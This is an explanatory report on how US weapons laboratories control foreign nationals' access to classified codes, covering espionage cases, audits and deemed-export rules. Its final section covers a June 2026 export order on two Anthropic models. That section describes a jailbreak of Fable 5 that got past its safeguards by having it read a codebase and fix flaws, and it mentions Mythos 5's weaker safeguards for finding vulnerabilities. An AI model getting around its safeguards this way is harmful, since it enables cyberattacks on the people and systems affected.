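According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Requesting Access (Cleared or Uncleared) for a Visitor*, visitors need approval from the Department's headquarters for any of these Sigma categories, unless they are cleared staff from elsewhere in the nuclear weapons complex, who must still arrange access with the office responsible for the programme. Livermore's secure facility is allowed to hold Sigmas 15 and 18 but not the other two, so even someone with an account on El Capitan should not find those there.

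The categories work better for documents than for codes. A report on one safety device belongs to one subject, but a weapons code might combine several subjects with decades of test results. The code's developers, who know it best, may need most of this material at once, which makes them the hardest people to limit to a small part of it.

### The British exception

British citizens regularly see US weapons information. Under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, the United States and Britain exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, including their design. Congress had changed the Atomic Energy Act that year to let the United States share such information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, but Canada had no weapons programme, so it did not qualify.

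Order 142.3C does not cover visits under the agreement. The Department of Energy handles them under arrangements made through the agreement and a separate security order. Much of the contact happens in joint working groups with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. A separate NNSA policy covers these groups, according to an export-control training presentation by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

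The headquarters procedures give an idea of how a classified visit works under any such agreement:

1. A federal official with a suitable clearance, who must be a US citizen, approves the visit.
2. The host confirms that the visitor has the right clearance and a need-to-know. A visitor without a US clearance brings a certificate from their own government.
3. If the visitor needs Sigma information, the Department requires a separate request.
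4. The meeting takes place in a limited area, though not in a vault-type room, where other classified material might be on the shelves.
5. A cleared US citizen escorts the visitor throughout, and the discussion has to stay within the scope of the agreement.

The host does not enter the visit in FACTS, the database for unclassified access, but has to keep the records for five years. Visitors wear the same kind of badge as people without a clearance, even if they have spent their careers designing British warheads. Other staff can't tell from the badge what a visitor may hear, so they have to ask the host.

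The exception depends more on the visitor's government vouching for them than on their nationality. The British authorities investigate and vouch for their own staff, and the agreement limits what the Americans may share. A British physicist who applied to Los Alamos from a university would not be covered by this arrangement, so for the classified code she would be in the same position as the Canadian.

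### Which of the four can reach a classified code

| Physicist | Eligible to apply for a Q clearance now? | Usual route to a classified code |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian, work visa | No, barring a rare exception | Green card, US citizenship, clearance |
| Chinese, work visa | No, barring a rare exception | Green card, US citizenship, clearance |
| Chinese, permanent resident | No, barring a rare exception | US citizenship, clearance |
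| US-Iranian dual citizen | Yes, if the job requires one | Clearance |

Only the dual citizen could soon work on the weapons code that the hiring group advises on. The laboratory would first have to show that her job requires a clearance, since she cannot apply for one herself. She would also need approval for that particular code.

Export law, the access review and the statutory ban all treat her like any other American. She needs a favourable suitability decision from the NNSA to be employed, but officials would probably first examine her ties to Iran in depth when she applied for a clearance. Investigators would ask about relatives there, foreign property and her use of her Iranian passport. Under the national guidelines for clearances, a second citizenship does not disqualify her by itself, but having close family within reach of the Iranian government could. If officials refused the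 clearance for that reason, export law would still let her read MCNP's source code.

The Chinese permanent resident may eventually be able to gain access to the weapons code by becoming a US citizen. Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, and this physicist has had a green card for six. Citizenship would make a clearance possible, but the investigation could still end in refusal, particularly if the physicist has parents or siblings in China.

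The two physicists on work visas would first have to get green cards, which can take years. Neither could see the weapons code in the meantime. The Canadian could work on unclassified codes at Los Alamos while he waited, but the ban would normally keep the Chinese visa holder out of the lab.

### Mixed teams

Only some members of the hiring group would be able to see the weapons code. The cleared members would work in two places, using different computers and passwords in each. Livermore has shared offices for people who lack a classified connection at their desks, and the workstations there can reach both the classified and the open networks, according to Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites*. The machines stay separate, but one person may use both in the same afternoon and has to remember which machine each fact came from.

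The split itself can reveal information. The Canadian would notice which colleagues disappear into a limited area before a deadline, and perhaps that they return suddenly interested in one kind of numerical error. He still couldn't open a classified file, but an intelligence service might want to know who works on what. The laboratory could reduce this risk by putting uncleared researchers in a separate group, but it would lose the exchange of ideas for which it hired them.

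### Shared libraries

Open and classified codes often need the same basic tools, such as routines for solving large systems of equations or drawing random numbers, so programmers put these in shared libraries. Sharing a library saves money, and people who use it for open science find bugs that also affect the weapons codes. Livermore copies many of its computing resources across the zones so that users find a similar environment in each.

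Suppose the Canadian maintains a random-number library that both the group's open code and the weapons code use. His changes would eventually reach the classified side, even though he could never have access to it. The clearance rules keep what is already there secret, but they do not establish that incoming software is safe. A careless or malicious change could make a classified calculation slightly wrong, so someone with a clearance has to test each new version before using it.

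Information can also leak in the other direction. If the library fails inside the weapons code, the cleared developer may want to tell the Canadian how to reproduce the error, but the temperatures and densities at which it failed could be classified. The developer can try to build a harmless example with the same fault, ask a classification expert to review the report, or repair a private copy. A private copy is the safest for secrecy, but it grows different from the open version and doesn't receive its later improvements.

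### Conversation

The rules cover speech as well as files, but a network partition can only restrict access to files. In conversation, speakers have to notice when they are about to disclose something the rules prohibit.

Open and secret codes share so much physics that this is easy to miss. A cleared colleague helping the Canadian with a shielding problem may suggest an approximation, forgetting that it came from a weapons code. There is no harm if the approximation is also in a textbook, but neither of them is likely to check.

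Laboratories rely mainly on training and on hosts. Jefferson Lab makes meeting organisers responsible for ensuring that participants understand what they may not discuss. Its 2021 plan exempted impromptu technical discussions with staff from the access process. This exemption is sensible for open physics, because nobody could file a request before every phone call, but it would carry more risk at Los Alamos.

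Separate networks and file permissions protect large simulation codes and AI model weights as long as the files stay where they belong, because nobody can recite a large code or billions of numbers. They don't stop someone from passing on a single idea in conversation, such as which approximation works or which approach failed, which takes only a sentence. Copying a file may leave a record that investigators can find years later, but a remark in a corridor usually leaves none, and the speaker may not know it was secret.

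## Espionage cases and audits that test the controls

Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist who copied weapons codes to an unclassified computer, was a US citizen with a Q clearance, so the rules on foreign nationals did not apply to him. His job gave him a reason to use some of the codes. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him.

### What Wen Ho Lee copied

Lee grew up in Taiwan, became an American citizen in 1974 and worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved files from the laboratory's classified computer system to its unclassified one, then copied them to portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The files included the source code of design programs, libraries of physical data, and input files describing the dimensions and materials of particular weapons. Someone with all of these could run the programs on a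 real design.

Many of the files were labelled "Protect As Restricted Data", a label the laboratory used for computer files that might contain secrets but that nobody had yet reviewed for classification. The government decided how to classify them only after it began investigating the copying, and the defence used this to argue that Lee had broken a handling rule rather than stolen secrets.

Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, gave senators a much darker account in his *Statement for the Record*. He quoted testimony from Stephen Younger, a senior weapons scientist, that the files represented the laboratory's complete ability to design nuclear weapons, built up over about 50 years. Freeh also said that Lee had deleted files to hide what he had done and had tried to get back in after the laboratory revoked his access, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve.

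Others doubted that the codes were worth so much by themselves. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2000) cited intelligence officials who said that the codes would help a bomb designer only when combined with actual test data, which Lee had not downloaded. This point is fair for a country starting from nothing but weaker for China, which had data from dozens of its own nuclear tests.

### The plea and the apology

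Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, and a grand jury indicted him that December on 59 counts. He faced life in prison if convicted on all of them, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Jailed scientist makes plea bargain* (2000). Democracy Now! reported that he spent nine months before trial in solitary confinement, shackled and with the lights always on.

The government's case weakened in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted that he had testified incorrectly at an earlier bail hearing about how Lee gained access to a colleague's computer. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count. He told the court that he had used an unsecure computer to download a document related to national defence, knowing he was not allowed to have it outside the secure area (News On 6's *Scientist free after plea*). He also said under oath that he had never meant to harm the United States and had never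 passed the material to anyone (The Irish Times' *Los Alamos scientist freed*). Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts.

Judge James Parker sentenced Wen Ho Lee to 278 days, one day less than he had already served. Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, but that his detention had already punished him harshly (The New York Times, *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case*, 2000). He then apologised for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held Lee (ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). Parker also accused officials of misleading him into thinking that Lee threatened national security (Sterngold, *Nuclear Scientist Set Free After Plea in Secrets Case*, 2000).

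The government defended the bargain as the best way to find out what had happened to the codes. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* said that Lee had agreed to a process for finding out. Investigators could not account for seven tapes, which Lee said he had thrown away at the laboratory. The FBI dug through the local landfill but did not find them. Lee's obligation to answer questions ended in September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restrictions Lifted as Wen Ho Lee Deal Expires*.

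The court record establishes that Lee copied material and kept it outside the secure system, where he had no right to keep it, but not that he gave it to China or anyone else. Either way, the copying was a serious failure for the laboratory, because the tapes left its control and nobody noticed for years.

Los Alamos lost track of secrets again in 2000, while Lee was in jail, when two hard drives disappeared from X Division. They turned up in June behind a copying machine. Administration officials told the Los Angeles Times that the drives could contain more important secrets than Lee's tapes. The FBI concentrated on a small group of people connected with the division, so the likely culprits were insiders in this case too.

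### The Cox and Rudman reports

The FBI first investigated Lee over a different suspected loss. In the mid-1990s, American officials obtained a Chinese document containing details of the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Investigators focused so much on whether Lee had passed on the warhead's design that they gave little attention to the codes.

In May 1999, a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on seven US warheads, including the W-88, over several decades. It also judged that the thefts had probably continued and would help China build smaller, more modern weapons.

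A panel led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, reported to President Clinton the following month. It looked mainly at how the Energy Department managed security, and found responsibility so scattered that the Department could not reform itself. The panel recommended moving the weapons programme into an agency with much more independence. Congress created the NNSA that October. It had also responded to the scandal with the moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries.

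The dispute over the Cox report was mostly about how much China had gained. An April 1999 intelligence assessment agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it also said that China had learned from open sources and its own research, and that the spying had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of its deployed missiles. In December 1999, Stanford University scholars published a critique accusing the Cox committee of factual errors and unsupported conclusions. Rudman's panel was harsh about the Department, but it also thought some people had exaggerated the damage.

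Another weakness in the case against Los Alamos was that hundreds of people in the Navy, other agencies and private companies had received documents with the same W-88 details. China could have got the details without any help from a laboratory, so investigators could not identify the source from the loss alone.

### The complaint of ethnic profiling

Lee's supporters argued that investigators had settled on him because he was Chinese-American. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said publicly in 1999 that ethnicity had been a major factor. Lee's lawyers asked for documents that might support a claim of selective prosecution, and Parker ordered the government to submit them to the court for review. Lee pleaded guilty before the documents were due, so Parker never ruled on the claim.

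Officials denied choosing Lee for his ancestry and pointed to his access to W-88 information, his trips to China and his contacts with Chinese weapons scientists. An internal Justice Department review led by Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, rejected the charge of racial bias but severely criticised the Energy Department's original inquiry and the FBI's reliance on it.

Lee's copying was real, but it does not settle the complaint. Investigators discovered its full extent only in 1999, after years of pursuing him over something else. One employee's violation also shows little about how many more violations they would have found by searching everyone in X Division as thoroughly.

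The complaint came up again during the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions that ran from 2018 to 2022. When the Department ended it, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no evidence of prosecutors acting out of prejudice, but he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. Neither statement shows whether investigators were more likely to open a case on someone of Chinese descent.

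Federal agencies that fund research must now carry out their security policies without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin. *Research Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that agencies assess whether their safeguards against discrimination work. The recommendation concerns grants to outside institutions, but the laboratories face the same risk of discrimination. Their access rules use citizenship and, for foreigners, birthplace, so a manager who treats naturalised colleagues with the same suspicion goes beyond the rules.

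### Four other cases

Gwo-bao Min, a Livermore engineer from Taiwan who had become a US citizen, came under suspicion in the late 1970s. The FBI believed he had given China information about the W-70, a neutron warhead. He left the laboratory in 1981, but the government did not have enough evidence to charge him. In 1982 an FBI wiretap on Min's telephone recorded a call from Wen Ho Lee, one reason investigators later became interested in Lee.

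Peter Lee (no relation to Wen Ho Lee), a naturalised citizen with a clearance, worked on laser fusion at Los Alamos. On a trip to Beijing in 1985, he told Chinese scientists about classified work on tiny capsules that researchers heat with lasers to imitate conditions in a nuclear explosion. He did this by talking and drawing, so no computer network could have recorded it. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to passing on defence information and to lying about a later trip. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, probation and a $20,000 fine. The government had declassified much of the information by then, which made a heavy sentence harder to justify.

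Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist from Argentina, had also become a US citizen. He worked at Los Alamos from 1979 until 1988 and had a Q clearance. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, also had one, and wrote and edited technical documents there until 2010 (Los Alamos Daily Post's *Convicted Spy Pedro Mascheroni Released From Prison*). About 20 years after the laboratory laid him off, he offered his services to an undercover FBI agent he believed was a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni said he could design and supervise the building of 40 nuclear weapons for Venezuela, including one aimed at New York, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015).

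A grand jury returned a 22-count indictment against the couple in 2010 (Department of Justice, *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data*, 2010). Both pleaded guilty in 2013. He was sentenced to five years in prison, and she was sentenced to a year and a day for conspiring with him and lying to the FBI (Department of Justice, 2014). The government did not accuse Venezuela of seeking the secrets. A sting operation shows that someone is willing to sell, but not whether a real buyer would have found the seller.

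Turab Lookman's offence was lying to a counterintelligence officer, not transferring secrets. He had worked at Los Alamos for at least 20 years, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. In June 2018, he told the officer that he had neither applied for a job with China's Thousand Talents Program nor been recruited by it. He later admitted in a plea agreement, described by KRWG, that the programme had accepted him and offered him money. He got five years' probation and a $75,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation*.

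The Energy Department banned its employees and those of the laboratories from such programmes only after Lookman had lied about his involvement. The current order on the subject dates from 2020, according to the department's Office of Inspector General.

### Would nationality rules have caught them?

| Person | Citizenship | Clearance | Material and channel | Outcome | Control that mattered most |
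|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwo-bao Min | US, naturalised | Yes | Suspected of giving warhead information to China | Left Livermore, no charges | Clearance reviews and need-to-know |
| Peter Lee | US, naturalised | Yes | Classified fusion research, in conversation | Two guilty pleas, a year in a halfway house | Reporting of foreign travel and contacts |
| Wen Ho Lee | US, naturalised | Q | Weapons codes, on an unclassified system and tapes; no proven recipient | One guilty plea, 278 days | Limits on copying, and logs that someone checks |
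| Pedro Mascheroni | US, naturalised | Q, while employed | Weapons design information, offered to a supposed Venezuelan official | Guilty plea, five years | Secrecy law, since he had no access left to remove |
| Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni | US | Q | Helped her husband | Guilty plea, a year and a day | Clearance reviews and monitoring of insiders |
| Turab Lookman | US, by one press account | Unconfirmed | Hid his ties to a Chinese talent programme | Guilty plea, probation and a fine | Disclosure of outside work |

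The first five were all US citizens when they came under suspicion, so nationality rules such as export law, the access order and the later ban would not have stopped any of them. Lookman's case is less certain, because the only description of his citizenship is in a news-agency story carried by LatestLY, *Ex-Los Alamos Lab Employee Sentenced to Probation for Hiding China Ties*, which calls him a US national.

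Most of the people in the table were born abroad, but an access order that covered naturalised citizens would still have placed Min, Wen Ho Lee and Mascheroni in a less strict category than a Chinese postdoctoral researcher, because Taiwan and Argentina are not countries of risk. Such a rule would also cast suspicion on every other naturalised scientist in the laboratories, including the US-Iranian citizen among the four physicists, to catch a handful of people over four decades.

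Foreign nationals may be absent from the table because the clearance rules worked. They could not open the weapons codes, so the people who could give the secrets away were cleared citizens. Their absence therefore does not show that nationality rules do nothing.

The table also contains only cases that became public. An intelligence service may prefer to watch a suspect, and a trial can force the government to disclose the secrets it is trying to protect. A foreign visitor who comes under suspicion can go home. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) mentions further espionage against the laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s, whose details remained classified. Foreign nationals at the laboratories had "played a prominent role" in some recent cases of possible theft or compromise. GAO's auditors learned about these cases in briefings, but outsiders cannot tell how many there were, what was at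 stake or whether the suspicions were correct.

### Scientists who returned to China

Much useful knowledge leaves the laboratories legally. Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research and development. China had selected at least 59 of them for a talent programme. Strider, which sells intelligence about such risks to companies and governments, linked returnees to work on hypersonic weapons, warheads that penetrate deep into the earth, jet engines and quieter submarines.

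*Los Alamos to the PRC* (Strider Technologies, 2022) follows up on a 2017 South China Morning Post article, which reported that so many former Los Alamos scientists were doing military research in China that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". The article did not name the members or their programmes, so Strider's analysts set out to identify them through open-source intelligence, connecting public information about careers and research.

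This method is good at showing where people went but much worse at showing what they took with them. A scientist who worked on materials at Los Alamos and later on armour in China may have used secrets, published science or skills from a third employer, and public records will look much the same in each case.

Only 15 of the 162 had been permanent staff, according to Fox News' *China recruited top scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory to aid military* (2022), so most had a shorter or looser connection with the laboratory. Strider's total averages fewer than five returnees a year over 34 years. Nobody can calculate what share went back without knowing how many Chinese scientists passed through Los Alamos and stayed in America.

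Foreign scientists can legally return home to work for their government. A returnee commits a crime by taking classified files or exporting controlled technology without authorisation, but not by remembering how to run an experiment. The deemed-export rule is meant for this situation. If BIS licensed the original release, officials already had to consider that the scientist might later return home with the same knowledge.

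China may not always gain when a scientist returns. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that scientists who stay abroad may be more productive and can still support Chinese research. That weakens the idea that each return is a clear loss to America, but it offers little reassurance to people worried about transfers, because a scientist can help China without leaving the United States.

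Counting prosecutions would also miss joint research, the subject of the December 2025 House investigation, because lawful partnerships do not lead to criminal cases.

### What auditors found about visitors

Audits avoid some of these problems because they check whether a laboratory followed its procedures, regardless of whether anyone was caught. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1988) covered 181 visitors from communist countries to the weapons laboratories. The rules required background checks on 176, but the Department of Energy did not get background information on 119 and completed only six checks before the visitor arrived.

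GAO's 1997 audit covered all visits from sensitive countries between 1994 and 1996. It counted both short stays and assignments of up to two years as visits.

| Laboratory | Share checked | Background checks | Visits from sensitive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| All three | 16% | 892 | 5,472 |

Government Executive (1997) reported that the laboratories checked 199 of 1,464 visitors from China and 451 of 2,237 from Russia. Coverage differed between laboratories because a 1994 exemption from the Department let Los Alamos and Sandia request checks only for visitors who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. The two laboratories had complained about costs and delays, which had forced them to cancel some visits. Livermore had not asked for the exemption. Its real coverage was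 somewhat higher than 44 percent because some visitors already had valid checks on file.

GAO identified 13 people with suspected links to foreign intelligence who had entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a check. The true number may have been higher, because the CIA refused to give the auditors its data on visitors, and the auditors could not confirm from Sandia's records whether another eight suspected people had entered.

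About 4 percent of the completed checks found adverse information. At the same rate, checks on the 4,580 unchecked visits would have found it in about 180 cases. This is only a rough estimate, because the laboratories did not randomly choose whom to check and the same person could visit several times. GAO could not confirm that any of the 13 had compromised security.

The Department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations but thought the auditors overstated the value of checks. Officials rarely turned anyone away because of adverse information. They usually let the person in with a stricter escort, a shorter stay, or access to fewer buildings and subjects. Without a check, however, the visitor's host had no reason to take these precautions.

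### Sensitive subjects and open corridors

GAO also tested whether laboratories recognised sensitive subjects. The laboratories had identified 72 visits that involved such subjects. GAO picked 167 other visits that looked doubtful and found numerous cases that the laboratories should probably have referred to headquarters. One British citizen was assigned to Livermore to work on three-dimensional simulations of implosions, which use the same kind of physics as codes that model nuclear weapons tests. Sixteen visits to Livermore concerned laser fusion research, which was on the Department's own list of sensitive subjects.

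GAO selected these visits by judgement, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for all visits, but they show how the mistakes happened. The host decided whether a subject was sensitive, and the office that processed the request generally lacked the technical expertise to question that decision. Laboratory managers said that the criteria were outdated and vague, and that much of the fusion research was published anyway. Export-control officials replied that a host could not know what a particular country lacked or planned to do with the information. Both groups were probably right, which is a good reason for someone other than the host to review the request.

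Livermore began using a weapons expert to review visits from sensitive countries in August 1996. Sandia gave the task to an export-control official that December. The current access order requires such a review everywhere.

Some foreign visitors could move around the laboratories' property protection areas unescorted at any hour. One laboratory left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway open to these visitors, and another sent a newsletter containing classified information to 11 foreign nationals. GAO found that nobody had fully tested how well the laboratories protected sensitive information in the areas foreigners used most.

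Later reviews found similar problems with computers and need-to-know. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reported in 2001 that Los Alamos and Sandia had put access controls on the vaults and classified computers holding their most sensitive information. However, the requirements for documenting need to know were so vague that managers interpreted them very differently. According to Lobsenz in Defense Daily, the Department's inspector general found some years later that one weapons laboratory let researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops, and that workers sometimes kept access to sensitive data after they stopped needing it. Those workers could easily be cleared citizens, whom the visitor rules do not cover.

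### What auditors found about deemed exports

In fiscal 2001, the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed-export licences and rejected three, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Chinese citizens accounted for 73 percent of the approvals. Officials attached security conditions to nearly every licence, and the Defense Department said it would not have accepted many of the applications without them.

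Nobody regularly checked whether employers obeyed the conditions. Commerce officials told GAO that their staff lacked the expertise to judge, for example, whether a foreign engineer had helped design a chip above the permitted level. They also could not monitor conversations between colleagues. GAO found that Commerce's monitoring, which the department described as effective, mostly consisted of checking whether companies had submitted their paperwork.

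Commerce also had trouble finding employers who should have applied for licences but hadn't. It screened thousands of visa applications from people abroad and found 160 cases to follow up, but had no system for tracking the outcomes of those cases. It did not screen people already in the United States who changed their immigration status to take a job. In fiscal 2001, about 15,000 people from countries of concern changed their status for jobs that might have involved controlled technology. GAO recommended that Commerce use all the immigration data and inspect licence holders according to risk.

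Nine years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found that Commerce had done neither. In 2006, Commerce had started a programme to monitor licence conditions, but it dropped the programme after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. The number of visa applications it screened had fallen from 54,000 in fiscal 2001 to 150 in fiscal 2009, because it now waited for leads from intelligence and other sources.

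Between fiscal 2004 and 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million specialist work visas in technical fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Deemed-export licences covered only 3,178 people from those countries, or about three for every thousand visas. Most of the others probably did not need a licence, since their work may have involved only uncontrolled technology or fundamental research. The gap is too large to give a useful estimate of how many employers broke the law. Over the same six years, the Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unauthorised releases, an average of roughly $160,000 each.

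Employers could also apply for licences they did not need. The National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences on Commerce's advice, and Commerce spent 17 months processing them before telling the agency that it did not need to apply. Confusion about the rule can therefore delay harmless research, while companies that have never heard of the rule do not apply at all.

### Hosts who did not know the rule

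In 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general interviewed 37 hosts at two sites to test how the rule works where it depends on individual scientists. Five of 19 hosts at General Atomics, a private contractor, and nine of 18 at Ames Laboratory in Iowa did not understand deemed exports or their duties as hosts. Many of these hosts had attended only one training session, according to the inspector general's *Contractor Compliance with Deemed Export Controls* (2004). Neither site was a weapons laboratory, and the sample was small, so the result provides little direct evidence about Los Alamos.

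One dispute from that inspection shows a common misunderstanding of the fundamental-research exclusion, which covers only a project's results. A foreign researcher at Ames could have seen or used potentially sensitive equipment, and Commerce officials said that people from certain countries would have needed a licence to use it. The Department's Office of Science answered that Ames had the necessary procedures and that the project was fundamental research intended for publication. The inspectors replied that their concern was the equipment, not the research, and they were right to separate the two.

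The inspector general had already recommended in 2000 that the Department define hosts' duties, but the recommendation was still open in 2004. The Department promised to issue a new order within weeks, and its nuclear security agency agreed to survey sites and carry out random reviews. A wider audit that January had also found gaps in how laboratories protected sensitive technology, although officials insisted that the Department as a whole controlled it adequately (Route Fifty's *Energy Department IG urges tighter security at labs* (2004)).

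More recent inspections have been less critical on some points. In August 2025, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) reported on how the weapons laboratories used exemptions from arms-export rules when they published research. It did not substantiate the allegation that prompted the inspection, but it made two recommendations for applying the exemptions correctly, which management accepted.

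The prosecutions suggest that the laboratories also need to watch the people they have already cleared. The Department set up an insider threat programme in 2014 to detect warning signs among employees and contractors, whatever their citizenship. ClearanceJobs' *National Laboratories the Weakest Link in Government Secrecy* (2023) reported that GAO criticised the Department in 2023 for still not having fully implemented the programme.

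## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals and two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later. Unlike the weapons laboratories' ban, the order covered people from every foreign country and applied to customers who only typed questions as well as staff who might handle the weights.

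### The models and the executive order of 2 June

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying system. Fable 5 has safeguards that make it suitable for the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and went to far fewer customers. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that malicious hackers might exploit its Mythos model's ability to find software flaws, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

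On 2 June, a week before the models' launch, President Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets developers show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release, so that officials can assess its hacking abilities and other security risks. Participation is voluntary, and a legal briefing on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to get a model early.

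Anthropic launched the models on 9 June, before the government had worked out the procedures. But Anthropic had let the US government and others test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, a notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for named exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

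The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to:

- send or take either model out of the United States
- send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within one
- release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including an Anthropic employee

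Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual website. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

Anthropic told the public that the order covered "any foreign national", but the letter used the export regulations' definition, which excludes lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An Anthropic researcher with a green card could therefore probably keep using the models.

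### Why Anthropic shut the models down for everyone

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the briefing on Mondaq. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Asking each user for a passport would not have solved the problem, because many customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Suppose an American bank has built Fable 5 into its programmers' coding tool. Anthropic receives requests from the bank's program and may not know who typed them. If one of the programmers is an Indian citizen on a work visa in Ohio, his request could count as a deemed export. Another legal briefing on Mondaq advised companies to look for such connections in internal tools,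 sales platforms and automated agents, and to find out which foreign employees could use them.

Anthropic's customers made an immediate nationality rule unworkable. Its own staff were a much smaller group, and the company could probably have identified its foreign researchers fairly quickly, because US employers have to check that new employees are allowed to work in the country.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

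Both sides agreed that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one for Fable 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later confirmed that the report of the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider.

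Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the demonstration found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models.

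More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Their support makes Anthropic's account more credible, but outsiders have not been able to compare the models on the same test. Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos also gave officials good reason to take a working jailbreak seriously.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

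Some observers suspected that the order was part of a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This is consistent with a vendetta, but officials may also have just been reacting to the one jailbreak that someone had shown them.

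Neither side's account explains why nationality should matter when a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The most likely explanation is that export law let the government act within hours, but only against exports and foreign persons. Anthropic's foreign employees then lost access because of a problem with a public product.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick first relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, he exempted organisations on an attached list, Annex A, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the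 list at any time.

The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed the same. For four days, a Canadian researcher at Anthropic could therefore use the less restricted Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, the version made for the public. This difference makes some sense for customers, because Mythos 5 went only to organisations that the government had approved, but it makes no sense for Anthropic's own staff.

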